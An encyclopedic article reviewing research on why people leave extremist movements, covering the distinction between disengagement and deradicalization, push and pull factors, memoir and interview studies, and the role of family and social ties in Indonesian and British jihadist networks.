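# How People Leave Extremist Movements: Disengagement, Deradicalization and What Drives Them

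## What counts as leaving an extremist movement

Disengagement is the process of ending or reducing involvement in an extremist movement, such as a neo-Nazi gang, a nationalist paramilitary or a jihadist network. Some people who disengage also give up the beliefs that justified the movement's aims or its violence, which researchers call deradicalization, while others keep those beliefs.

Research on terrorism long dealt mostly with why people join. The psychologist John Horgan, whose vocabulary much of the field now uses, pointed out in *Deradicalization or Disengagement?* (2008) that scholars tended to lose interest in terrorists once they had stopped, which is when they are most willing to talk. By then governments had begun to run programmes for prisoners and fighters, and *Leaving Terrorism Behind*, which Horgan edited with the Norwegian researcher Tore Bjørgo, collected case studies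 from Colombia, Yemen, Saudi Arabia, Indonesia and elsewhere. People called these deradicalization programmes, but many seemed to Horgan to aim only at getting participants to stop terrorism rather than at changing their beliefs. The difference matters because a parole board that looks for changed conduct will release people whom a board looking for changed beliefs would keep in prison.

### The terms

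An extremist movement is a group or network whose ideology treats an out-group as an enemy and justifies hostile action, often violence, against it. The out-group is anyone outside the members' shared identity, whether racial, religious or national. This definition follows *Extremism* (Berger, 2018), which calls a belief extremist if it holds that the in-group can never succeed or survive without hostility towards outsiders. That hostility can range from verbal abuse to genocide. Under Berger's definition, it is extremist to demand the deportation of all of a religion's followers, but not to disapprove of its tenets. States can be extremist too; one of Berger's examples is the Jim Crow laws, which enforced racial segregation in the United States. Research on exit mostly covers non-state groups, because most of it comes from terrorism studies and terrorism has come to mean mainly violence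 by such groups.

Reintegration means building a life in ordinary society after leaving, and it is separate from both disengagement and deradicalization. The University of Oslo's *No single path*, an overview of how people join and leave the far right, describes it as a firm foothold in society with a family, a job and a social network. Some former members never get that far because they left only in part. Some of them quit the group but still hold its views, while others no longer hold the views but stay friends with members. Even people who leave completely can face stigma, shame or mental illness.

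Researchers sort the reasons for leaving into push factors, which are bad things about life in the movement, and pull factors, which are attractions outside it. Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan, in *Turning away from terrorism*, list seven push factors, including unmet expectations, disillusionment with comrades, the strain of living in secret, and burnout. Their pull factors include competing loyalties, a job, the wish to marry, money and amnesty. Only one of the seven push factors is loss of faith in the ideology, so a member can have several reasons to leave while still believing in it. Altier and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme is descriptive and doesn't explain why the same factor leads one member to leave but not another. Exit barriers, such as fear of reprisal, the risk of prosecution or the lack of any other life, explain part of the difference because they can hold back a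 member who wants to leave.

### Behaviour and belief

Horgan distinguishes disengagement, a change in what a person does, from deradicalization, a change in what a person thinks. Either can happen without the other. He drew this distinction from interviews he began in early 2006 with former members of more than a dozen movements. Almost all of them had disengaged, but in his judgement none had deradicalized. Some had left only for a while and then returned, to their old role or a new one. One interviewee, a radical Sunni preacher in the Lebanese city of Tripoli, argued that if nothing was wrong with being radical, it was offensive to speak of deradicalization.

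The finding supports a fairly modest claim. Horgan's pilot study included 29 former terrorists and 23 supporters and family members, according to *Walking Away*, the Wilson Center's summary of a talk he gave there. That is a small group, and Altier and colleagues warn that former terrorists who agree to talk may differ from those who don't, and may use their accounts to justify themselves or pursue political goals. In the main text of his 2008 article, Horgan describes all of the disengaged interviewees as still radical, but in an endnote he writes "most".

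Selection can also bias the results in the other direction. Renee Garfinkel, whose telephone interviews with former militants Horgan discusses, found people who had changed their whole outlook, but everyone she spoke to was by then working for peaceful change. Horgan's own interviews show that people can leave terrorism with their convictions in place, but not how many do.

A person may have given up extremist behaviour, extremist beliefs, both or neither. Speckhard and Ellenberg's *The Disengagement and Deradicalization Debate*, which draws on interviews with 261 militant jihadists and 51 white supremacists, describes a real person in each of these four positions.

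| | Still believes | Has stopped believing, or begun to |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Mohammed Khalifa, a leading ISIS propagandist. While he worked in the group's media department he dismissed accounts of its injustices as rumours. | Lukas, of the German far-right group Die Rechte. He stayed on because the group gave him friends, an identity and a sense of worth. |
| Inactive | Janet Louise, who gave up active membership of the NSM, an American neo-Nazi organisation, because of harassment. She still voiced white supremacist views. | TM, once a leader of the German branch of the Ku Klux Klan. He "retired" in 2002 and, by his own account, fully deradicalized only in 2012. |

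Outsiders can most easily overlook Lukas's case because from a distance he looks like any other member. He was not unusual. Twelve of the white supremacists told Speckhard and Ellenberg that they had stayed after their beliefs began to shift because they feared losing their closest friends and even relatives. ISIS members in the same position more often stayed because of threats and restrictions on movement. The ISIS accounts call for some caution, since many of Speckhard's interviewees were prisoners, who have good reason to say they stopped believing long ago.

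A person can also move from one position to another, as TM did. German intelligence officers told him that, as leader, he would go to prison if the group committed a violent act. He thought of his three children and withdrew, still convinced that he was doing his duty to the white race. He then spent ten years as an inactive believer.

The four cells are a simplification. *The Attitudes-Behaviors Corrective (ABC) Model of Violent Extremism* (Khalil, Horgan and Zeuthen, 2022) separates sympathy for violence from involvement in it and treats each as a continuous scale. In *The ABC Model* (2020), the psychologist Clark McCauley prefers steps. Opinion rises from neutrality to sympathy with the terrorists' goals, then to justifying their violence, and finally to feeling a moral duty to join in. Action rises separately, from inertia to legal activism, then to illegal radicalism, and finally to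 attacks on civilians. Deradicalization is any move down the opinion scale, and disengagement is any move down the action scale, so a man who gives up bombing for illegal protest has partly disengaged. McCauley knew of no study that had measured individuals repeatedly on both scales, so a history like TM's depends on what the person remembers and chooses to tell.

### Leaving a role, leaving alone, leaving under force

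Members can leave a role without leaving the group. Horgan describes terrorists who move into support work after marrying or having children, and others whom the leadership reassigns to political campaigning before an election. Someone who used to carry out attacks may now put up posters or store weapons. His hardest example to classify is the person who digs a roadside hole a few hours before someone else puts a bomb in it.

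Whether a bomber who becomes a quartermaster in the same group has disengaged depends on the definition. Horgan's book *Walking Away From Terrorism*, whose definition is reproduced in *Rehabilitating the Terrorists?* (Horgan and Braddock, 2010), defines disengagement as a change of role, usually associated with less violence, that need not involve leaving the movement. Altier and colleagues define it as ceasing terrorist activity and shifting to a new role outside the organisation. The bomber has disengaged on Horgan's definition but not on theirs. A count of people who have "disengaged" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses. Rabasa (2011), in a study for the RAND Corporation, avoids some of this ambiguity by naming renouncing violence, leaving a group and rejecting a radical worldview separately.

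Exit may also be forced. Dalgaard-Nielsen, in a review of research on leaving violent extremism, counts death, imprisonment and expulsion from the group as involuntary disengagement. She confined her review to voluntary exits, in which people turn away by their own choice, because outsiders might use the reasons behind them to encourage more. Horgan adds cases where the organisation itself falls apart, for instance after it agrees to give up its weapons. A group can expel members for misusing its money or guns, even if they have no doubts about the cause. Prison ends a person's operations but may change nothing else, and Horgan observes that it strengthens some inmates' identification with the movement.

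Many exits are partly forced and partly voluntary. Nobody arrested or expelled TM, but he probably would not have retired in 2002 without the threat of prison.

Finally, people leave individually or in groups. In Colombia, Horgan and Braddock report, whole paramilitary units demobilized because their leaders decided to. Commanders handed over lists of names, and the fighters surrendered their weapons at a ceremony and registered for benefits. The fighters had little choice, and some remained loyal to their group's objectives. Guerrillas who deserted individually from the FARC, the country's largest rebel movement, usually left for personal reasons, such as fear of excessive punishment, disillusionment with leaders, or a belief that the group could not win. Horgan and Braddock suggest that these voluntary leavers come closer to being deradicalized. That seems generous, since someone can fear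 their commander or expect to lose and still believe in the cause.

When a group leaves violence collectively, its members still have individual reasons for leaving. In *Disengaging from Terrorism*, Ferguson (2016) interviewed former loyalist paramilitaries about how they moved away from violence after Northern Ireland's 1998 peace agreement, and focused on the push and pull factors that helped or hindered each of them.

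### Is it enough that the violence stops?

People who run exit programmes have to choose a goal, and experts disagree about which it should be.

McCauley argues for giving up on changing opinions. He estimates that 99 percent of people with extreme ideas never move to extreme action, and notes that many others act first and acquire the ideas later, having joined out of love for a member, loneliness, or a desire for status and risk. If so, belief is a poor guide to danger. He cites internet polls from 2016 in which 8 to 10 percent of American Muslims said violence against civilians in defence of Islam was often or sometimes justified. A state that treated that answer as a warning sign would be watching a very large number of harmless people. *Seeing through Troubled Water* (2025) similarly concludes that prevention becomes less accurate when it conflates extremist beliefs with extremist acts,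 and recommends using behavioural warning signals instead.

Arguing about belief may also be a waste of effort. McCauley reports that parole officers in Britain found it useful to stop disputing their clients' grievances about Western policy in Muslim countries and instead ask whether jihadist violence did anything to help. He gives no figures on how those clients fared. There is also an argument from principle that fighting terrorism does not require fighting free speech or even extremist ideas. A liberal state punishes people for what they do, so on this view someone who has stopped breaking the law has met its demands, even if their opinions are still repellent.

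Northern Ireland is the most useful test case. Under the 1998 agreement, paramilitary prisoners were freed early provided that they kept to the conditions of release and their organisation kept its ceasefire. They did not have to renounce the cause. Horgan and Braddock cite a count of 450 prisoners released, of whom 20 lost their release licences. Sixteen of those, under 4 percent of everyone released, lost them after re-arrest for terrorist-related activity. But these prisoners had leaders who had endorsed the peace and could discipline anyone who broke it, which a lone jihadist leaving prison in Birmingham does not have. Some of those released may also have joined dissident groups without anyone noticing.

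Speckhard and Ellenberg hold that a former member whose beliefs haven't changed remains at risk of going back or of supporting the group from a distance. Durnescu agrees in *Deradicalisation or disengagement?*, arguing that lasting disengagement has to address ideology because ideology shapes what people think they ought to do. This argument is more theoretical than empirical, but it exposes a gap in McCauley's case. His 99 percent are people who never acted, whereas a former member has already acted once and may still have the contacts and the skills. The key question is whether the reasons for stopping will last, and Janet Louise's might not. She withdrew because opponents were publishing her details and stalking her, and she described nothing to her interviewers that would keep her out if those opponents lost interest in her.

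Ibn Omar's story, which Speckhard and Ellenberg themselves describe, counts against this. He was a 14-year-old would-be suicide bomber who escaped from ISIS to Turkey and stopped believing in the group about seven months later. Months after his interview, ISIS operatives persuaded him to help free his home from Kurdish forces, and a land mine killed him on the way back into Syria. Speckhard and Ellenberg accept that a change of belief is not enough on its own, and call for a new social circle and another source of meaning as well.

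Practitioners increasingly favour a compromise. CREST's *A Guide to Deradicalisation & Disengagement Programming*, from a British centre for security research, makes disengagement the overall aim and treats deradicalization as one of several ways to reach it, alongside new social ties, a changed identity, better mental health and non-violent ways of meeting personal needs. The guide still recommends that every programme offer some work on beliefs for clients whom it suits.

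Part of this dispute is empirical. Researchers could in principle compare former members who keep their beliefs with otherwise similar ones who drop them, and see which group returns to violence more often. The comparison needs a definition of deradicalization that leaves out risk. Horgan's book calls people deradicalized when they are no longer at risk of violent activity, which settles the question by definition. The comparison also needs a way to measure belief, and in 2010 Horgan and Braddock found no programme that had identified valid and reliable indicators of successful deradicalization, or even of disengagement.

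The rest of the question is political, and better data would not settle it. Suppose 2% of people who kept their beliefs returned to violence, compared with 1% of those who gave them up. Someone would still have to decide whether that difference entitles a state to demand that the other 98% change their beliefs, and whether the state should concern itself with their lawful support for a violent movement.

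## Finding out why members leave: the weight of disillusionment

According to Altier (2021), in *Violent Extremist Disengagement & Reintegration*, research on why people leave extremist movements relies primarily on interviews with former members, though larger statistical studies have begun to appear. Other researchers read memoirs. Both are people's own accounts of their decision, often given years later. Researchers turn these accounts into data by coding them, which means listing possible reasons for leaving and marking the ones that appear in each account.

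The same memoirs can yield quite different percentages for the same factor, depending on what coders count. Suppose a former bomber writes that he was exhausted for his last two years underground, and that he finally quit because his commander was stealing money. A coder who marks everything the man experienced before leaving would count exhaustion, but one who marks only his stated reasons would not. A stricter coder might mark only reasons that played a large role.

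### Eighty-seven memoirs

Earlier studies had identified push and pull factors but not how common each one was. To find out, Altier, Boyle and colleagues coded 87 autobiographical accounts by people involved in terrorism in *Why They Leave* (2017). According to *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the study, these were English-language books from 1912 to 2011. The writers included bomb makers, lookouts and propagandists from left-wing, right-wing, nationalist and religious groups. Some were still involved when they wrote.

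The team counted every exit, even when one person had several. They found 185 engagements, meaning sustained periods of involvement in a terrorist group, and 170 disengagements, meaning sustained periods without involvement that followed an engagement. Authors averaged nearly two exits each, so going back was common. The team then classified each exit as individual or collective, and as voluntary or involuntary. They were mainly interested in people who chose to leave while the group carried on.

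The researchers could compare voluntary exits with involuntary ones. If members who resigned had complained about their leaders as often as members who were arrested, such complaints would be an ordinary part of membership and would not explain why people resign. If those who resigned had complained more often, their complaints may have contributed to their decision.

Authors more often cited push factors than pull factors as playing a large role, and experiencing certain push factors made a person more likely to choose to leave. The decision to leave was most strongly associated with disillusionment over the group's strategy or actions, its leaders, its other members and the author's own daily activities. Burnout also mattered to some extent. Pull factors such as a job or a marriage contributed to some exits, but the team found no statistically significant link between them and the decision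 to leave.

Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29 percent of decisions to leave. Bosley (2020), in *A Sustainable Approach for Disengaging Violent Extremists*, reports a talk in which Altier said that loss of ideology accounted for only 16 percent of cases. The 29 percent probably covers every exit in which loss of faith played some part, and the 16 percent only those in which it was a main reason. Bosley doesn't say so, however, and wrongly describes the memoirs as interviews, so the lower figure deserves less weight. Even by the higher figure, about seven in ten decisions to leave did not involve loss of faith.

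This doesn't mean that seven in ten of those who left still believed. Some may have lost their faith later, and others may never have had much, since Altier notes that people also join because someone forces them to, or for a salary, loot or companionship. Such people are probably rarer among those who write memoirs than among members generally.

Authors who were less committed to the ideology when they left were more likely to report a pull factor. Weak believers may be more open to an attractive job or partner, but the job or partner may also have weakened their belief. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

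Fear of becoming a victim of violence was one of the least common push factors. Peace Science Digest takes this as a sign that military action does little to make individuals leave, and suggests that it may even bind a group together. The data don't fully support this, because military pressure can also make a group's strategy fail, and a member who quits for that reason will report disillusionment with the strategy rather than fear. Memoirs may also underreport fear, since few people write one to present themselves as frightened.

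### What members become disillusioned with

Windisch, Simi and colleagues (2016), in *Disengagement from Ideologically-Based and Violent Organizations*, define disillusionment as the realisation that a person's idealised expectations consistently fail to match everyday reality. Windisch, Ligon and Simi (2017), in *Organizational [Dis]trust*, show in more detail what that can involve. They recorded life history interviews with ten former left-wing and ten former right-wing extremists in the United States, all given pseudonyms, and the transcripts came to 3,018 pages. They borrowed their coding scheme from research on ordinary organisations, where trusting an organisation means thinking that it is competent, that it is honest and fair, and that it means you well.

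Fourteen of the twenty complained of incompetence, fifteen of dishonourable or hypocritical members, and thirteen of a group that treated its own people badly. These figures add up to 42 complaints, but the count per person adds up to only 39, with five people making one kind of complaint, eleven making two and four making all three. The interviews are more useful for the content of the complaints than for the counts.

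Complaints about strategy can be practical or moral. Paul, a left-wing activist, lost trust in his group after police arrested him at an impromptu protest. He had been willing to take risks he knew about in advance, but he was angry that poor planning had exposed him to one he didn't. Roger, a white supremacist, noticed that people who talked of holy war couldn't get a hundred supporters to turn up. He kept his beliefs but was "done with the organizations". Neither man objected to the cause. Other members come to think the group has done something wrong. The push factors in Chernov Hwang's study of 50 Indonesian jihadists included a sense that things had gone too far and disappointment with hardliners, according to Zitha, Pinheiro and colleagues (2024) in *Recruitment, Affiliation, and Disengagement Among Men in Terrorist Organizations*.

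Leaders matter partly because people judge a whole organisation by them. According to earlier work on institutions that Windisch and colleagues cite, people overgeneralise from vivid incidents involving those in charge. A member can then lose all trust in the movement after one bad decision by a commander, even if most of his comrades have treated him well.

Fellow members can be just as disappointing. Rachael, a former member of a white supremacist group, said it had come to attract drug users, drunks and men who beat their wives, and she didn't want her child near them. A movement that preaches white superiority is especially open to this disappointment because its own members' behavior can contradict its claims. At a party to celebrate the birth of Jared's son, another member beat Jared up for living among Mexicans. Eight of the ten right-wing interviewees described infighting, compared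 with two of the ten left-wing ones. Left-wing interviewees more often complained that their comrades had failed to support them after outsiders harmed them. With only ten people on each side, the difference may not hold elsewhere.

Daily life can also disillusion members, though they can apparently tolerate a lot of hardship as long as everyone shares it. Marco, a left-wing activist, got up at 4:30 in the morning, often without a chance to shower, while others in the group had cars and slept in nice houses. He seems to have minded the inequality more than the hardship, because he thought everyone should share the dirty work equally.

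A member can have all of these complaints and still believe in the cause. Some of the complaints depend on that belief, because someone who didn't care about the cause would have less reason to mind that the group was serving it badly. That may be why loss of faith appears less often in the memoirs than disillusionment with the organisation.

### From disappointment to exit

Former members often say that the group lacked something they had expected when they joined, that they kept their doubts to themselves for a while, and that an event then made them decide to leave.

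Members join with different expectations. Someone who joins for protection may discover that the people most likely to attack him are in his own group. Organisational psychologists use the term "psychological contract" for the unwritten obligations people think an organisation has towards them, and they find that trust falls when people think it has broken the contract. Disillusionment doesn't necessarily require high hopes. Windisch and colleagues cite a study that followed new employees over time. Those who had trusted their employer little at the start became especially distrustful once they thought it had broken a promise.

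Doubts can stay private for a long time. Marco never complained about the cars and the houses, but he kept away from the others and thought about what he had got himself into. Paul said he had been too close to his group to let himself be critical. According to Windisch and colleagues, some organisations also encourage members to cut themselves off from friends and relatives who don't share the belief, which leaves a doubter with fewer people to talk to.

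The event at the end can be sudden, as it was for Jared, who stopped going to functions after the beating.

Ashley's exit took longer and doesn't fit the sequence neatly. She had been in a radical environmental group for years when she became the victim of a violent crime. She asked her fellow activists for help and got none. It struck her that they barely knew one another, even though she had known them for a long time. The friends who did support her were apolitical. She came to think that the group cared about its members as organisers and not as people, and she began to distrust its intentions. She was also starting to burn out. She still took part for a time, but compared herself to someone in church "mumbling the hymns" without believing the words. Then she gradually withdrew, moved in with a sibling and decided to finish college.

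In Ashley's account, her private doubts came after the event, a crime that apparently had nothing to do with the movement but mattered because of how her comrades responded. Her story is also hard to code as push or pull. The group's indifference is a push factor, while her apolitical friends, the sibling and the college degree look like pull factors, but the kindness of those friends was part of what made her comrades' indifference so obvious.

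Some people may leave without a triggering event. Kenney and Chernov Hwang studied members of al-Muhajiroun, an Islamist network in Britain, and of the Indonesian group Jemaah Islamiyah. Zitha and colleagues list reasons for leaving from that research, including disagreements over strategy, burnout, new friendships and the wish to marry or study. All of these could build up without any single incident. People who changed their minds slowly may also later pick one incident as the turning point because it makes the story easier to tell.

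### Gangs, cults and churches

Disillusionment is common among people who leave terrorism, and it would help to know whether the same is true of people who leave other kinds of groups. Windisch and colleagues reviewed 114 studies from 1970 to 2015 and compared four types of group. Two raters read each study and recorded which reasons for leaving appeared in it.

| Type of group | Studies | Studies that found disillusionment | Most common pull factor |
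|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist groups | 36 | 21 (58%) | Social relationships (20 studies) |
| Cults, new religions and social movements | 25 | 17 (68%) | Social relationships (7 studies) |
| Mainstream religions | 30 | 17 (57%) | Family (15 studies) |
| Street gangs | 23 | 5 (22%) | Family (18 studies) |

These are shares of studies, not of people, so a study in which one person in fifty mentioned disillusionment could count the same as one in which everybody did. Samples ranged from a single participant to 48,499, and the reviewers did not weight the studies by size or quality. Fifteen studies did not report their sample size.

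Disillusionment appears in about as many studies of people leaving ordinary churches as of people leaving terrorist groups, so it can't be mainly a reaction to bloodshed. It seems to be a common reason for leaving any organisation that asks for commitment to an ideal. Churchgoers complained that their churches were intolerant and unable to adapt to social change. Former members of new religious movements complained of manipulation and inconsistent teaching, and some who had expected a comfortable life found that the group withheld health care and made them work for food and shelter.

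Gang members are the exception, in that they report disillusionment less often. Gangs have no shared ideology, so they may raise fewer hopes, and members who did report disillusionment had often made less money than they expected. The difference may also be partly due to what researchers ask. Criminologists have long theorized that families and jobs draw people out of crime, so those who study gangs may ask more about children than about ideals.

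In the studies of terrorism, disapproval of violence came up 14 times as a reason for leaving, and being a victim of violence came up 5 times. Gang members, by contrast, mostly talked about the fear of getting hurt.

The review also agrees less with the memoirs than it first appears to. It finds disillusionment in 21 studies of terrorism and social relationships in 20, too small a difference to show that push factors matter more. Its category of disillusionment is broader, since it can include disillusionment with a group's beliefs, which *Why They Leave* treats separately as loss of faith. The review records only whether a reason appeared, whereas the coders of the memoirs also judged how much it mattered. Friends and partners may play a part in many exits without being the main reason the person gives.

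More recent work has not settled the matter. Zitha and colleagues found only seven studies to include in their 2024 review, all with male samples. They list a full set of push and pull factors for one of the seven, although its title describes a comparison of two ISIS magazines.

### How far to trust the accounts

People write memoirs for a purpose. *108 terrorist memoirs, analyzed* (Shapiro, 2014) gives the example of Abu Iyad, who published his in 1978 while he was head of the Palestine Liberation Organization's intelligence wing and hardly a neutral observer of it. Such books are still worth reading. *In Their Own Words* (Altier, Horgan and Thoroughgood, 2012) points out that autobiographies cover most of a life and show how their writers saw their situation and made decisions. *Telling stories of terrorism* (Copeland, 2019) assumes that militants' accounts are more than attempts to justify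 the cause or play down responsibility. Shapiro adds that terrorists who write about themselves can accidentally reveal their groups' weaknesses. A passing complaint about lazy comrades is probably more reliable than a chapter explaining why the author left, because the author had less reason to shape the complaint.

Memoirs probably exaggerate disillusionment and understate fear and financial incentives, because "My leaders betrayed the cause" is a more flattering reason for leaving than "I was afraid" or "they offered me money". The effect on loss of faith is harder to predict, because an author may exaggerate it to look reformed or hide it to keep the respect of old comrades.

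Even honest accounts contain errors of memory because, as Windisch and colleagues acknowledge, people reinterpret events each time they recall them. Someone who left ten years ago and is glad of it will easily remember early signs that the leaders were frauds, even if they didn't see them that way at the time.

The missing accounts are a bigger problem. There are no memoirs from members who died before they could write one, or from most of those who left quietly. A woman who drifted out of a movement at 22 because she married and moved to another town has no dramatic story to offer a publisher and may not want anyone to know she was a member. If exits like hers are common, the memoirs undercount pull factors, perhaps by a lot. Interviews have a similar problem. Windisch and colleagues found their first interviewees partly among former extremists with a public profile, took advice from Life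 After Hate, an organisation that helps people leave the far right, and then asked each interviewee to suggest others. People unknown in those circles were unlikely to be included. Altier also notes that the research as a whole over-represents Western cases.

Few studies compare people who left with members who stayed, and without that comparison a high rate of disillusionment among leavers proves very little. In a hypothetical movement of 100 members, ten leave in a year, eight of them disillusioned. If 72 of the 90 who stay are also disillusioned, then 10 percent of disillusioned members left (8 of 80) and 10 percent of contented ones did (2 of 20), so disillusionment made no difference. If only 18 of the 90 are disillusioned, then 31 percent of disillusioned members left (8 of 26), compared with about 3 percent of contented ones (2 of 74). Interviews with only the ten who left could not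 distinguish the two cases, because eight of the ten would be disillusioned in both.

This objection applies fully to the distrust study. All twenty interviewees had left, and the coders searched their transcripts for signs of distrust, which they would presumably have found among many active members too. The review's design has the same problem. Windisch and colleagues found 14 studies of people whose beliefs had changed while they stayed in the group, but excluded them because the review was about exit.

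*Why They Leave* does better because it includes people who left involuntarily. Someone whom the police arrested was still a member until that day, and so can stand in, imperfectly, for those who stay. Groups may expel members for complaining, and counting them among the involuntary exits would make disillusionment look less important than it is. There is also an opposite bias, because readers expect an author who resigned to explain why. That gives the author more reason to describe disappointments than one who went to prison, even if both had the same number.

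*Re-Purposing the Push-Pull Model to Describe Signature Patterns of Terrorist Disengagement* (La Palm, 2017) compares studies of four settings and argues that each organisation has its own pattern of exit, which pooling many groups in one sample hides. An average over a century of memoirs may not describe any actual group, and someone who wants to know why people leave a particular movement would do better to ask those who left it.

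Horgan's finding that people can leave without giving up the ideology is the most secure. A few credible cases are enough to support it, and Roger had nothing obvious to gain by telling his interviewers that he was still a believer. We can also be fairly confident that disillusionment with the organisation is common among people who leave, since it appears in memoirs and interviews from very different groups. The claim that push factors outweigh pull factors is less certain, because people who left quietly are missing from the evidence and the review finds the two about equal for terrorism.

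A caseworker cannot use any of these studies to work out how likely a particular member is to leave. A man who complains about his leaders may be about to leave, or he may stay and keep complaining for another ten years.

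## How social ties hold members and help them leave

Whether a disillusioned member leaves depends partly on the people close to him. Ali Imron, who took part in the 2002 Bali bombing, has repeatedly said that he objected to the plot. He argued against it without success, but went along because one of the masterminds was his older brother Mukhlas. The political scientist Julie Chernov Hwang tells his story in *New research shows why terrorists quit terrorism* (The Monkey Cage, 2018), along with that of a former trainer for a jihadist group in Poso, on the Indonesian island of Sulawesi. The trainer was on the most wanted list when he decided to surrender. His mother told him that she had prayed for this every day, and after prison he moved back in with her and his siblings.

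According to the Washington Institute, a recruit to the 11 September 2001 plot named Rashid may have dropped out because his family discovered what he was doing and took away his passport. This claim comes from Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who organised the attacks, so it may not be reliable. Ziad Jarrah, who later piloted one of the planes, thought about withdrawing in the summer of 2001, but a comrade talked him into staying.

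### Ties inside the movement

Ties inside a movement make leaving hard. A member whose wife, in-laws and friends all belong may lose all of them at once. These ties also limit what he hears. If everyone he trusts is a member, he learns about the movement's enemies, and about people who have left, from people who want him to stay. A parent or old friend outside can weaken both effects by giving him a place to live and a different account of events.

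*Why they join*, by Chernov Hwang and Schulze, describes four routes into Indonesian jihadist groups: study groups, local conflict, kinship and schools. On every route, recruits' circles of friends shrink until they include only members. Such close ties also form in groups that aren't extremist. *Leaving ideological groups behind*, based on interviews with 27 former members of groups that included cults, white supremacist organisations and military special forces, describes their cohesion as a significant barrier to leaving.

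Jemaah Islamiyah, the Indonesian network whose members carried out the Bali bombing, tied its members to one another more closely than most extremist groups do. An outsider could spend two to five years in study circles before taking the oath, but members' sons could join sooner. In Carnegie Council's *Why Terrorists Quit in Indonesia* (2018), Chernov Hwang describes families in which the grandfather had fought in an Islamist rebellion and the father had gone to Afghanistan. The son went to the group's schools, joined while in high school and later married another member's daughter. A man with this background may know nobody outside the group whose opinion he values.

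In RSIS's *Jihadist Disengagement from Violence* (2016), Chernov Hwang reports that doubts about targets or leaders often started Indonesian jihadists thinking about leaving but were rarely decisive, because loyalty to seniors outweighed them. Members had also learned a principle of obedience, "I hear and I obey". She therefore gives disillusionment less weight than studies of memoirs do.

A member of Jemaah Islamiyah could leave by going inactive or calling himself a sympathiser, and keep his friends in the movement as long as he didn't publicly denounce it. This made leaving easier, but it also kept him in contact with old comrades who might want him back.

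### Who left and who stayed in Britain and Indonesia

*Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2021), by Michael Kenney and Chernov Hwang, compares Jemaah Islamiyah with al-Muhajiroun, using interviews with both people who had left and people who had stayed. Jemaah Islamiyah decided to disband in June 2024, according to RSIS's *Indonesia*. Al-Muhajiroun, a British network, campaigned for an Islamic state through street preaching and provocative protests. It did not itself carry out attacks in Britain, although some former activists did.

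Kenney and Chernov Hwang's study draws on 58 interviews from 2010 to 2019, according to Peace Science Digest's *Push and Pull Factors in Disengagement from Islamic Extremist Organizations*. They asked all interviewees how they had joined, what they did in the group and how they had learned to do it. They also asked former members why and how they had left and how they had fared since, and current members why they had stayed.

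Those who left al-Muhajiroun most often complained about its confrontational style, which some thought counterproductive and harmful to other Muslims. Some disagreed with a leader whose reading of scripture kept changing. Many were burned out and saw old friends outside the network getting ahead in their careers and private lives. People who left Jemaah Islamiyah complained of their leaders' mistakes, dogmatism and decisions about bombing, but generally did not question the ideology. They were also less likely to burn out, which the study links to their long socialisation into the group.

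Ties outside the group helped people leave in both countries. In Britain, relatives and friends who disapproved of the activism but stayed in touch helped draw activists out. In Indonesia, members made new friends and encountered new ideas that led them towards more mainstream movements. Jobs, education and parenthood also drew people away from both groups.

Those who stayed also had grievances about how their group operated, but they had not lost faith in the ideology, changed their priorities or grown out of activism, and they remained loyal to their leaders. Such grievances therefore can't be enough to make someone leave.

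The explanation for staying is less convincing, because activists who are asked why they remain will naturally mention their beliefs and their leaders, whatever else keeps them there. In Jemaah Islamiyah, the people who left had mostly kept the ideology too, so belief can't be the main difference between them and those who stayed. Loyalty to leaders, changed priorities and outside friends are more likely to explain the difference.

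Kenney's *What is to be Done about al-Muhajiroun* gives more detail on the British side. Between 2010 and 2015 he interviewed 48 activists and eight former activists, then tried to find out what had become of the 48 by about 2017. At least 13 were still involved, and seven had left without turning to violence. Another nine had become involved in terrorist plots in Britain or had gone to join ISIS or other militants in Iraq and Syria, and five more had tried to go. Kenney lost track of 18, so his figures can't show what share of activists leave.

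The nine show that not every departure is good news, because they left a network whose rules forbade attacks in Britain for something more violent. Kenney thinks government pressure on their preaching helped push some of them towards it.

Most of the activists who stayed were leaders and veterans. They had typically joined young and studied closely with the network's founder, Omar Bakri Mohammed, and most carried on into their thirties or later despite arrests and prison. Ordinary activists usually stayed between a few months and a few years. Closeness to Bakri may explain why the veterans stayed, but the keenest recruits may also have been the ones who sought him out.

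### Cutting off the outside

Al-Muhajiroun never fully isolated its activists. They met every week in closed study circles, where they also shared meals and socialised, but many still had parents and Muslim relatives who disputed their reading of Islam. Kenney lists growing tired of these arguments among the reasons people left. He adds that activists with close relatives in the network found it harder to leave.

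A group in Bima, in eastern Indonesia, came much closer to shutting out other views. For *Social Relations, Radicalisation, and Disengagement in the Pro-Islamic State Group in Bima*, Rahmah (2026) interviewed former leaders, members and supporters there in early 2025. The group was based in Penatoi, an urban village where supporters reportedly dominated seven of the twelve neighbourhood units. Members lived close together, ran their own school and took over a public mosque. One leader, whom Rahmah calls AQ, found his follower Sofyan a job and a wife whose parents also followed AQ. Sofyan then became a teacher at the school and mosque. Leaving the group would have risked his work, his marriage and his standing with his in-laws.

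AQ renounced the ideology and left in 2021, and other key leaders left over the next three years. Sofyan estimates that only 15 to 20 percent of the group followed them. Interviewees said the others stayed because of pride, fear of ostracism and economic dependence on the group.

Loyal members also punished people who left by dismissing them from the school, barring them from preaching at the mosque and pressing their wives to divorce them. When prisoners who had sworn allegiance to the Indonesian state came home, loyal members refused to greet them in public, and some encounters turned into fights. Loyal members called them apostates and infidels, which also gave other members a reason to ignore what they said about the group. The government took over the school in 2024, but supporters moved their children's lessons into private homes.

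### When the community honours its militants

In Penatoi, people released from prison often gain status among their neighbours, who see them as having sacrificed something for their beliefs. Prison could also raise an activist's standing in al-Muhajiroun, but only within a network of a few dozen people whom most other British Muslims disowned.

Outside ties alone are therefore not enough to help a member leave. A father who never joined but is proud of his son's part in the struggle can shelter him without giving him a reason to leave, and the son may fear losing his father's respect if he does. Chernov Hwang conducted more than 100 interviews with members of Indonesian extremist groups (she puts the number of people at 65 in The Monkey Cage and 55 in Carnegie Council). All the interviewees who remained committed to violence had parents who supported it, while all who successfully returned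 to ordinary life had the support of family, friends and mentors.

In extreme cases, a family acts as the extremist cell. In May 2018, three Indonesian families, with children as young as eight, carried out suicide attacks in the city of Surabaya. The reported mastermind was the father of 16-year-old Firman Halim. Witnesses reportedly saw Firman crying inconsolably at dawn prayers before he rode to a church with his older brother, carrying explosives, and blew himself up.

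### Leaving with someone you trust

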